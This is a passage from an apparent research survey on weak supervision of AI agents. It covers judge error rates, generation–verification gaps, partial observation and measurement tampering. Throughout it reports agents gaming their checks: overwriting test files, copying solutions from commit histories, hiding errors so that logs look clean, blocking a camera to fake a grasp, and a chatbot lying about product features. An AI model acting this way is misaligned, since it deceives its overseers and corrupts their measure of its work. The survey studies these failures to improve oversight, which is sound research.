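| The same, but g = 0.3 for the ceiling model | 42 | 58 | 58 | 1.00 |
| The same, but f = 0.4 for the ceiling model | 42 | 58 | 80 | 0.42 |

Equal errors still make PGR noisier. In the second row, the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling model shrinks from 40 points to 32, so the same sampling noise moves PGR more. The ratio is still right on average, and more test tasks would solve the problem, but they would not correct the last three rows, where the errors are unequal.

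Unequal errors can arise without anyone exploiting the scorer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers wrongly reject more work as policies get stronger, the pattern in the fourth row. The success rates from Lù and colleagues show how large the effect can be. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the experts passed Llama 3.3 on 22.4 per cent of tasks, Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 55.1. If these were a weak supervisor, a student and a ceiling model, PGR would be 0.33 using the experts' scores, 0.68 using a GPT-4o judge's and 0.90 using those from the benchmark's rules. None of these agents trained another, and each attempted fewer than 100 tasks, so the exact values mean little. But the three scorers judged the same agents on the same tasks, so the difference in PGR comes entirely from the scoring.

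Training makes the case in the third row especially likely. A policy drifts towards whatever its reward wrongly accepts, and if the true score accepts the same bad work, the student's *f* rises while the weak supervisor's does not change. The most harmful errors are therefore the ones the policy can learn to exploit, and a low error rate before training offers little protection against them. The student trains on the proxy reward, not the true score, so it learns to exploit errors in the true score only if the two share a weakness, as two language-model judges often do. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. A second judge is therefore a poor source of true scores for a policy trained against the first.

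If *f* and *g* are known, rearranging the formula gives the true score as (measured − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*). In practice, researchers estimate both from a sample that people have also labelled. If a judge has *f* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1 and the agent's true score is two-thirds, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues implies that a 95 per cent interval 10 points wide would require about 540 labelled trajectories, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Grading about 340 trajectories by hand and ignoring the judge would be just as precise. If both error rates were 5 per cent, the judge would be worth using, because only about 100 labelled trajectories would be needed.

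One sample of human labels is also not enough for all the models in a study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing the same estimates of a judge's error rates for different models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each. That assumption is in doubt in a weak-to-strong experiment, so people need to label separate samples from the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. The student's sample should come from the checkpoint whose score the study reports.

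### Keeping the true score out of training and selection

Researchers must not use the true score to train the student, or to choose between its checkpoints, settings or training methods. If the student trains on it, the true score becomes another proxy reward, and researchers have no independent way to detect whether the student is exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly passed responses containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. Errors that a policy cannot trigger usually do much less harm. In another experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without the errors. However, a different model collapsed when only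 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong.

The ceiling model has to train on ground truth, so it can learn to exploit the scorer. If it does, its measured score is too high and the student's PGR too low, as in the last row of the table. Training the ceiling model on one set of tests and scoring all the models on another reduces this risk.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score overstates performance even when the scorer makes no errors. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 60 per cent, and a researcher measures each on 200 tasks. The standard error is about 3.5 points. If the sampling errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 66.5 on average. With the supervisor at 40 and the ceiling at 80, this raises the measured PGR from 0.5 to 0.66. Checkpoints from one run, measured on the same tasks, tend to share their errors, so the inflation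 is usually smaller. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of tasks removes it.

The true score can also leak into training before a study begins. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model in the audit could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for at least some tasks. A model that has memorized the expected fix passes tests that reject other correct fixes, so its *g* is lower than that of a model that has not. Larger models probably memorize more than small ones, which would give both the student and the ceiling model an advantage over the weak supervisor that does not come from supervision.

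Other leaks occur while the agent works. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, could overwrite the test files and score 100 per cent without solving anything. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Repeated submissions to a scorer can also reveal its hidden labels. It is safest to write the final test tasks privately, run their tests on a machine the agent cannot reach, and score each model on them once, after making all training decisions.

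## Theory: when checking an agent's work is easier than doing it

Weak supervision of a stronger agent works only if the supervisor can judge work it could not have done itself. Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between how well a model or person can do a task and how well they can check the results. An experiment on weak supervision needs a task where this gap is in a middle range. If the supervisor can check everything, its verdicts are as good as ground truth and there is no weak-to-strong problem to study, while verdicts no better than chance provide no training signal.

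Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, and the weak supervisor passes 80 per cent of the good attempts and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, it passes 24 good ones and 21 bad ones, so 53 per cent of the passed attempts are good. Training on these gives the agent better examples than its average work. But suppose training also teaches the agent to make its failures look convincing, until the supervisor passes 80 per cent of them too. It now passes 24 good attempts and 56 bad ones, so only 30 per cent of the passed attempts are good, the same as with no supervisor. The gap between the supervisor's pass rates for good and bad attempts has closed even though the supervisor hasn't changed, because that gap depends on the agent's policy as well as the supervisor.

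In the notation of the previous section, where *f* is the rate of false passes and *g* the rate of false fails, keeping only the passed attempts raises the true success rate *p* by

p(1 − p)(1 − f − g) / (share of attempts passed)

In the example, the gain is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.45, or 23 percentage points. The factor (1 − f − g), known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Training in the example reduced it from 0.5 to 0. The gain is also zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, because all its attempts then have the same outcome.

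### Different definitions of the gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the gap as the gain just calculated. A model produces many answers and a verifier scores them. The gap is the average true score after reweighting the answers by the verifier's scores, minus the average before reweighting. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each task by the largest possible gain on that task. It is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0.33 in the example before training, so it gives the "middle range" a scale.

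Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same name for a measure with the opposite meaning, in which a large gap indicates poor checking. A model answers each question K times, and a verifier chooses one answer. The gap is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K, minus the share on which the verifier chooses a correct one. The table applies both definitions to the example. The last column assumes eight independent attempts at each task, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and a random choice among the attempts the supervisor passes.

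| | Good attempts passed | Bad attempts passed | Good share of passed attempts | Gain from filtering (Song and colleagues) | Successes missed (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect supervisor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70 points | 0 points |
| Weak supervisor, before training | 80% | 30% | 53% | 23 points | 41 points |
| Weak supervisor, after training | 80% | 80% | 30% | 0 points | 64 points |

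A better supervisor could still find the missed successes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to find them by combining 33 imperfect checkers, all open language models. Their method, Weaver, uses correct answers for only about 1 per cent of the questions. If the checkers err independently, two accurate ones agree more often than two inaccurate ones. Weaver can therefore estimate each checker's accuracy, and weight its vote, from the agreement rates of many pairs and a rough overall success rate from the labelled questions. With 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7 per cent of the time, averaged over four sets of questions. The figure was 72.2 per cent for majority voting and would have been 91.9 per cent for a perfect checker.

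This is a large gain, but it may not carry over to training. The estimates assume the checkers make independent errors, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding checkers helped less and less because the checkers shared biases on hard questions. Some of the checkers were also as large as the model they checked. Most importantly, Weaver only selected among finished answers. A policy trained on its verdicts could learn to produce wrong answers that most of the 33 checkers accept.

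In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the gap between doing a task and checking it to mean that the rule for judging a result is simpler than the rule for producing one. In RLHF, developers can train a policy directly on people's preferences, or fit a reward model to the same preferences and train the policy on fresh outputs that the reward model has scored. The paper uses the gap to explain why the second method usually gives better results, even though fitting a reward model cannot add information. It also proves that the two methods lead to the same policy if the possible reward models correspond exactly to the possible policies and training finds the true optimum.

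They explain the difference in practice by arguing that training finds simple rules more easily than complicated ones. In a maze, for example, the reward only has to distinguish paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall from those that don't, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. Once the simple reward is learned, training needs to search only among policies that score well under some simple reward. To test this, they had models summarize online posts, a task where a much smaller reward model chose summaries about as well as one the size of the policy. Learning a reward first helped in their normal experiments. When they cut the summaries to two words, which made writing one about as simple as judging it, the advantage shrank to at most about 1 percentage point. It disappeared when they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text, a reward that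 can't be computed without already knowing a good answer.

Swamy and colleagues predict a bigger advantage on agentic tasks, which require more planning, but they did not test this. If they are right, a weak supervisor is more useful for providing rewards than demonstrations, and the difference grows with task length. However, their reward models learned from people or GPT-4o, which were not weak supervisors on this task. A weak supervisor may teach a reward model a rule that is simple enough to learn easily but wrong.

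A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular supervisor to check. Song and colleagues tested models on small Sudoku puzzles, which are hard to solve but easy to verify. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 per cent of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1 per cent, and filtering added nothing. On factual questions, filtering added less than 1 point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Research on weak supervision therefore has to measure the gap for the actual supervisor, and Song and colleagues' definition suits this best.

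### Errors that repeat

A positive gap at the start of training may be enough, or it may disappear within a few steps, depending largely on whether the supervisor repeats its mistakes. In the example, 53 per cent of the attempts that passed the supervisor's first check were good. If its mistakes are random, a second check of those attempts raises the share to 75 per cent and a third raises it to 89. If it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same attempt, the second check passes everything the first did, and the share stays at 53 per cent because the supervisor cannot recognise any of the bad attempts that remain.

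Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the theory for random mistakes. They analysed training that compares each attempt with the average of its group, as in the invoice example with eight attempts. If *b* is the share of bad attempts at a task, they find that it changes over time as

db/dt = −η(1 − f − g) b²(1 − b)² / σ

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of Youden's index determines everything else. Above zero, bad attempts die out; at zero, nothing systematic happens; below zero, they take over. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, where the team added the errors artificially, showed the same switch at zero. The equation also shows that an agent that never succeeds (b = 1) never starts to learn.

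According to this theory, any supervisor slightly better than chance would eventually produce a perfect agent. Some evidence suggests that random errors are fairly harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that raising both error rates from 5 to 40 per cent lowered the best reward on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.851. These are single runs, though, and the best reward during a run can hide a later decline. Gupta and Joshi note that Rad and colleagues' own runs at an index of 0.3 ended at 14.6 to 16.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.8 without errors, and were worse when most of the errors were false passes. The theory allows for slower learning but predicts the same final accuracy, so either the runs were too short or the equation leaves something out.

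The more important limitation is that the error rates in the equation describe one moment, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, and can change as the policy does. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong ones, so its *f* was 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives a likely reason. Weak models contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Those figures compare different models, but the judge's *f* rose about as sharply in Wang's mathematics experiment while a single policy trained. The example's rise from 30 to 80 per cent is therefore quite realistic.

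Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired different sizes of Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did. A small model checking a larger one did not always produce a positive gap. Selection can use up the gap even without training. When Song and colleagues had a verifier compare answers in a knockout tournament, each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because the remaining wrong answers were increasingly those the verifier overrated.

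### What length and tools do to the gap

The result of a long task can be easy to test even when the steps that led to it are hard to judge. Anyone can check whether the invoice program now prints today's date, but few people could say whether action 17 was sensible. The reverse also happens. If an agent plans ten years of maintenance for a bridge, a supervisor can check its data and arithmetic, but nobody will know for years whether the plan was good. Even within one task, trajectories with the same outcome reward can differ in whether the recorded evidence supports their intermediate work, as *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) observes.

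When a supervisor checks every step, it wrongly rejects more good attempts as tasks get longer. Suppose it objects to 1 per cent of sound steps, and each bad attempt contains one bad step, which it misses half the time. If it rejects any attempt with an objection, it passes 67 per cent of good attempts and 34 per cent of bad ones at 40 steps. At 150 steps, it passes 22 and 11 per cent. If the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, 46 per cent of the passed attempts are good at either length, so the gain from filtering is the same. Reporting only that gain would hide the fall in Youden's index from 0.33 to 0.11 and the rejection of nearly four-fifths of good attempts at 150 steps.

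Giving the verifier tools can also close the gap between it and the agent. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the trajectory of an agent using a graphical interface, then operates the interface itself to look for evidence. This verifier succeeded more often than the agent it was checking. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a workspace, tools for gathering evidence and reusable instructions for checking. The model then chose better among its own attempts at long tasks than it did with any other method they compared.

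Tools that make checking easier help people build reliable agents, but they can invalidate an experiment on weak supervision. If a small model supervises a coding agent and can run the code against a thorough set of tests, the supervision comes from the tests, and the small model's weakness hardly matters. Removing the tools restores the gap between supervisor and agent, but the experiment then measures the effect of a restriction that a real supervisor might not have. A better choice is a task where the available tools can check only part of the work. For instance, running the invoice program on the agent's own machine would not reveal that the agent had changed the time zone.

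### Why a strong student might surpass a weak teacher

So far the supervisor has only had to recognise good work. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* points out that if the student instead learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, the best possible result is the weak policy or a target derived from it. A student that does better must be contributing something of its own. The usual explanation is elicitation, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Ryoya Awano and Taiji Suzuki, formalises this explanation for reward models.

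They represent a prompt and its reply as a list of *d* numbers, x, and assume that the true reward is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = r<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>·x) + … + r<sub>K</sub>(θ<sub>K</sub>·x)

Each θ is a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the *d* numbers, and the reward for a task depends only on how far x lies along that task's direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a smaller space of *s* dimensions, but has not taught the strong model the direction itself. This is like having identified the hundred features of a patch that might matter for daylight saving time, but not how to weigh them. The weak model is a small network that has already learned the approximate direction for one target task. The strong model draws examples that lie almost entirely in that task's smaller space, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed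 version of the scores.

Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model then finds the target direction from a number of examples that grows roughly as s<sup>3/2</sup> and does not depend on *d*, apart from logarithmic factors. It also keeps the directions it had learned for other tasks if it devotes enough of its network to them. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the target part of the network reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect, and the part for another task stayed near 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps and had largely overwritten the other task. But fine-tuning had to use examples from the whole *d*-dimensional space, so much of the advantage comes from knowing which part of the space to take examples from, rather than from the weak teacher's scores.

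Surpassing the teacher also has a narrow meaning in the theorem. The strong model's guaranteed error on the target task cannot fall below the weak model's, but the strong model surpasses the weak one because it also retains abilities the weak model never had. Burns and colleagues instead found students that were more accurate than their teachers on the same task the teachers had labelled. The theory explains how a weak signal can bring out an ability, but it does not predict a positive PGR on that task.

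Several of its assumptions fail for an agent that acts over many steps. The examples come from a fixed distribution, and the weak model's error is small only on average over that distribution, so the error could be large in the new situations that a policy reaches as it trains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* reports this problem in practice. Its method can fail when the weak model's improvement is not meaningful in the states that the student visits.

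The weak model must also start out nearly right, with an error of the order of 1/√s (about 0.09 in the simulation), so the theorem would not cover a supervisor that passes 30 per cent of bad attempts. The reward is a sum of separate parts, whereas an agent's success often depends on several conditions holding together, such as a correct patch and an unaltered test machine. The supervisor has access to all of x, and x receives a single score, so neither partial observation nor credit assignment arises. The proof also requires the target reward to be the same at equal distances in opposite directions, which excludes a reward that simply rises with a feature. Awano and Suzuki analyse how the reward model learns its directions, but not whether its final scores are accurate, and they never train a policy on those scores. The theory therefore gives a reason to hope that a weak supervisor can train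 a good reward model, but no assurance about an agent trained to score highly on it.

### Checking a task before the experiment

None of these theories can tell a researcher in advance whether a given task has a suitable gap, but a small pilot study can.

1. Decide what the supervisor will see, which tools it may use and how long it has for each attempt. All later measurements apply only to this arrangement.

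2. Collect attempts from the untrained strong agent, several per task, and obtain their true scores. Drop tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Song and colleagues used 128 answers per question, which is too expensive for most agents. Zhang and colleagues paid over $100,000 for about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each.

3. Have the supervisor judge the attempts without the true scores, and calculate *f*, *g* and Youden's index. With rates like those in the example, 200 independent attempts determine the index to within about 0.13, which is enough to rule out both chance and perfection. Attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so a real pilot needs more.

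4. Repeat the calculation within each task. A supervisor that passes everything on easy tasks and nothing on hard ones has a positive index overall, but it cannot tell two attempts at the same task apart, and group-based training learns only from such differences.

5. Try the cheapest mechanical check available, such as running the code. If it agrees almost perfectly with the true score and the supervisor could use it, choose another task.

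6. Show the supervisor the same attempts twice to see whether it repeats its mistakes. Then test it on harder material, such as failures from a more capable model, or the attempts it rates highest out of a large pool. If *f* rises sharply, the gap will probably shrink during training, which makes the task suitable for studying reward hacking. If *f* hardly moves, a good result in the main experiment may only mean that the agent found nothing to exploit.

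## Theory and tests of supervisors who see only part of the trajectory

A supervisor who can recognise good work may still reward bad work if they cannot see the part that matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used an early form of RLHF, in which a person compares pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. It showed that the method could teach Atari games and simulated locomotion from the choices of non-experts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case where the same method failed. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI gives no figures for this case, so it shows that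 the failure can happen but not how often. The MONA study, covered later, recreates the problem in a gridworld with a camera that the agent can block.

### The return that training maximises

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such failures. In their model, the agent sees the complete state, while the supervisor sees only observations *o*, such as the lines of a log. From these the supervisor forms a belief B(τ′ | o), which is the probability that trajectory τ′ produced the observations. The supervisor then values an attempt τ at the average true return under that belief:

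G<sub>obs</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>τ′</sub> B(τ′ | o) G(τ′)

When comparing two attempts, the supervisor prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−βΔ</sup>), where Δ is the first attempt's observed return G<sub>obs</sub> minus the second's, and β is how consistently the supervisor chooses the better-looking one. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G<sub>obs</sub>, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, and treats it as the true return. Training therefore maximises J<sub>obs</sub>(π), the average of G<sub>obs</sub> over the trajectories a policy produces, instead of the average true return J(π).

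Suppose an agent has to install a package and can use either of two commands. Each succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a success earns a reward of 1. The plain command logs either a success or an error. The quiet command suppresses all output, which lowers the reward by 0.1 because it makes later faults harder to trace. Many commands print nothing when they work, so a supervisor who sees no output believes that success is 90 per cent likely. The supervisor doesn't suspect that anything was hidden, so doesn't subtract the 0.1.

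| | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quiet command | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training picks the quiet command, which is worse, and would do so for any belief above 60 per cent. A supervisor who knew that the agent always suppressed its output, and how often the installation worked, would correctly value the quiet command at 0.5. Lang and colleagues show that observed and true returns agree whenever the supervisor knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. These conditions are hard to meet in practice, partly because the policy keeps changing during training.

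### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a trajectory as the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. They then define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed return.
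- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return.

The quiet command is a case of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. When the command fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time, its true return is −0.1 but its observed return is 0.9, an overestimate of 1.0. The average overestimation error is therefore 0.4, compared with zero for the plain command.

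Overjustification is when an agent gives up too much true return to make a good impression on its supervisor. Suppose the plain command now logs only errors, and a more sceptical supervisor thinks a blank log means success only half the time. The plain command's observed return falls to 0.3, although its true return is still 0.6. A verbose command proves each success with a long log, but the time spent reading it lowers the return by 0.1, so the command's true and observed returns are both 0.5. Training picks the verbose command because its observed return is higher. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

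Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for true return with one that is optimal for observed return, where neither is optimal by the other standard. The second policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The reason is short. For any policy,

J<sub>obs</sub> − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the other one raises J<sub>obs</sub> and lowers J, so J<sub>obs</sub> − J grows. This means overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. If overestimation has risen, the change is deceptive inflation, because J<sub>obs</sub> rose too. If underestimation has fallen, it is overjustification, because J fell too.

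The theorem covers a wide range of tasks because it follows directly from the definitions, but it doesn't give the size of the error. It also assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops earlier, and the theorem doesn't establish what the policy will do at that point. Observations are assumed to depend only on the environment, which excludes agents that report on their own work. The supervisor is also assumed to have a belief about every possible trajectory, whereas a real person thinks about a few features of the situation. Lang and colleagues regard their model of human choice as optimistic, so they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

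The researchers tested the theory on small simulated terminal tasks with a synthetic supervisor. In one, the agent could install Nvidia's CUDA software with normal logging, install it with errors hidden, or skip it. As the researchers varied the penalty for hiding errors and the supervisor's suspicion of blank logs, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. A similar task with verbose logs matched the predictions in all but four settings. These experiments confirm the calculations in small simulations, but they did not involve language models or real people.

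### Correcting for what the supervisor believes

Developers who know how a supervisor interprets observations can account for this when they fit a reward. Lang and colleagues prove that, with exact knowledge of the supervisor's beliefs and unlimited comparisons, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant and an "ambiguity". This ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that leave the supervisor's choices the same. In the installation example, the supervisor assigns zero probability to output being suppressed. The choices would therefore be the same whether suppressing output carried a penalty of 0.1 or earned a bonus, so no learning method could infer the penalty from them.

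In some tasks the ambiguity disappears, and small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred return. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the truly optimal policy, while the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. A bigger obstacle is that the method requires knowing the supervisor's beliefs, which differ from person to person. For a language-model judge, researchers could probably estimate them by showing it many partial logs with known outcomes. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining partial evaluations, which take less effort, with a few complete ones, or letting the supervisor question the agent.

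### What an experimenter can hide

Researchers can restrict a supervisor's view in several ways, each of which imitates a different real limitation.

| What the supervisor sees | Real limitation it imitates | How it may differ from the real case |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | A customer receives only the finished work | A real customer may discover faults later |
| Actions without reasoning | A developer keeps the agent's reasoning private | Removing the reasoning takes away misleading explanations as well as useful clues |
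| A shortened log | A reader has little time, or a model has a small context window | A program cuts at fixed points, while a tired reader skips what looks routine |
| A summary written by the agent | A manager relies on an employee's report | A fixed set of summaries misses how training would change them |
| Actions without tool results | A user cannot see the web pages or files that the agent read | A real user can sometimes look them up |
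| An answer without its source text | A reader lacks access to the documents, or the expertise to use them | Having no access is different from failing to understand |

A supervisor who sees only the final output can miss serious harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a run that destroyed the only copy of a long experiment and wasted weeks of computation. The paper compares giving a whole trajectory a single verdict to judging a household robot by whether it made the coffee, without noticing that the robot had set the kitchen on fire.

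Any experiment that restricts what a supervisor sees needs a condition in which the same supervisor sees the whole trajectory. The difference between the two conditions measures the effect of the restriction. Errors that remain with the full view come from the supervisor's ability, the instructions or the time available. Without this control, a researcher could easily mistake a supervisor that cannot understand the task for one that lacks information.

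### Judges without the source text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included this control. They tested judges on 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the answer depended on an article the judge could not read. In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro read the article and argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. A program marked which quoted passages appeared in the article. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

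Every judge was most accurate when it could read the article. Without the article, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or unaided, except that debate did not improve on Gemma 7B's unaided accuracy. In the text-only tasks without a hidden article, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering unaided. This suggests that debate helped on the first three sets largely because it gave the judge parts of the missing text. Kenton and colleagues note that in an earlier study of one of these sets, verified quotes seemed to contribute more to accuracy than the arguments did.

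A single adviser who controls what the judge sees is a worse source of information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues also examined consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. That answer was correct for 88 per cent of the hidden-article questions, but judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In the equivalent form of debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly.

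These experiments involved no training, and the tasks were questions rather than long trajectories. They also imitated a difference in ability by hiding information from judges, an approach Kenton and colleagues consider too narrow. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats this concern and creates the difference in several ways, including by choosing human judges who are not experts in the subject.

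### Supervisors who see measurements instead of outcomes

Sometimes a supervisor can see only indirect measurements of the outcome, such as test results. Measurement tampering is when the agent changes these measurements without achieving the outcome, as the invoice agent did when it altered the test machine's time zone. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying how to detect it. Each has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the outcome did not occur ("fake positives"). In the untrusted part, a detector can learn from the measurements but not from the true outcomes.

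The simplest dataset contains short Python programs in which a robber tries to take a diamond from a vault and a protector tries to keep it there. Three measurements check the vault for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in its printed description. In a typical fake positive, the diamond is gone, a hard rock has replaced it, and altered code produces the other two readings. Each training set had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent were fake positives and 40 per cent real positives. The other datasets cover stories about an AI system with a profit target, texts that may or may not meet certain conditions, and functions that may be correct or merely pass their tests.

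Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its internal representations. One method trains a simple classifier to distinguish cases where the measurements disagree from consistent cases. The disagreements may be failed attempts at tampering, so the classifier might also recognise successful ones. This method did best on the stories, but it was far worse than a detector trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the detector trained on true outcomes. On function correctness, the most realistic of the four datasets, no method significantly narrowed the gap.

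The researchers created the tampering themselves, using handwritten code templates, prompts to GPT-4 and deliberately faulty functions. The datasets therefore test whether a detector can compensate for a supervisor's missing information at one moment, but not whether it would still work after an agent had trained against it.

### Training on feedback from people who cannot check the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models on feedback from evaluators with a restricted view. A chatbot advised a simulated customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The chatbot saw the features and prices of three products, but the customer relied mostly on what the chatbot said. The customer then bought one product or none. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one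 divided by the price paid. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and evaluator, and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters played the chatbot.

When the chatbot was trained on customer satisfaction measured straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. One trained chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, true utility rose above zero. The same pattern appeared in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, and feedback given after the simulated outcome also did better in an online study with human participants.

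The evaluator was much larger than the chatbots, and extra information alone reversed the result, so missing information explains the failure much better than a lack of ability does. The study is therefore a good test of partial observation but not of weak supervision as a whole. Its tasks were also short conversations whose outcomes were easy to simulate, whereas a simulation of ten years of bridge maintenance would be much less reliable.

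### Whether showing the supervisor more helps

An ideal reasoner can ignore whatever is irrelevant, so more information cannot harm its judgements, but a real supervisor may overlook the important line in a long log or believe something misleading in it.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured the effect of showing a judge more of the trajectory, using 400 simulated customer-service runs. A scripted agent handled 100 cases correctly, and a program made 300 faulty versions by changing one step or the final reply. Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters judged each run, either from the customer's request and the final reply or from every step. In 200 of the faulty runs, such as those where the agent gave a refund without the required eligibility check, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run.

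The reply-only judge flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi's measure is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on correct ones, which is Youden's index calculated on matched pairs. It was 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the judge that saw every step and had instructions to check them, which flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the index was 0.69. The judge therefore needed to see more than the reply to detect these faults, and instructions to check the steps improved detection further.

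Seeing every step did not help when the fault was an invented promise in the reply, where the index was 0.18 with every step and 0.16 with the reply alone. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, saw every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless. The advantage of seeing every step also disappeared on natural failures. The 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 cases itself, and automatic checks found faults in 13 of them. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The same calculation gives indices of 0.46 and 0.38. This difference means little with so few failures, and the checks could not detect every type of fault. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on planted faults alone.

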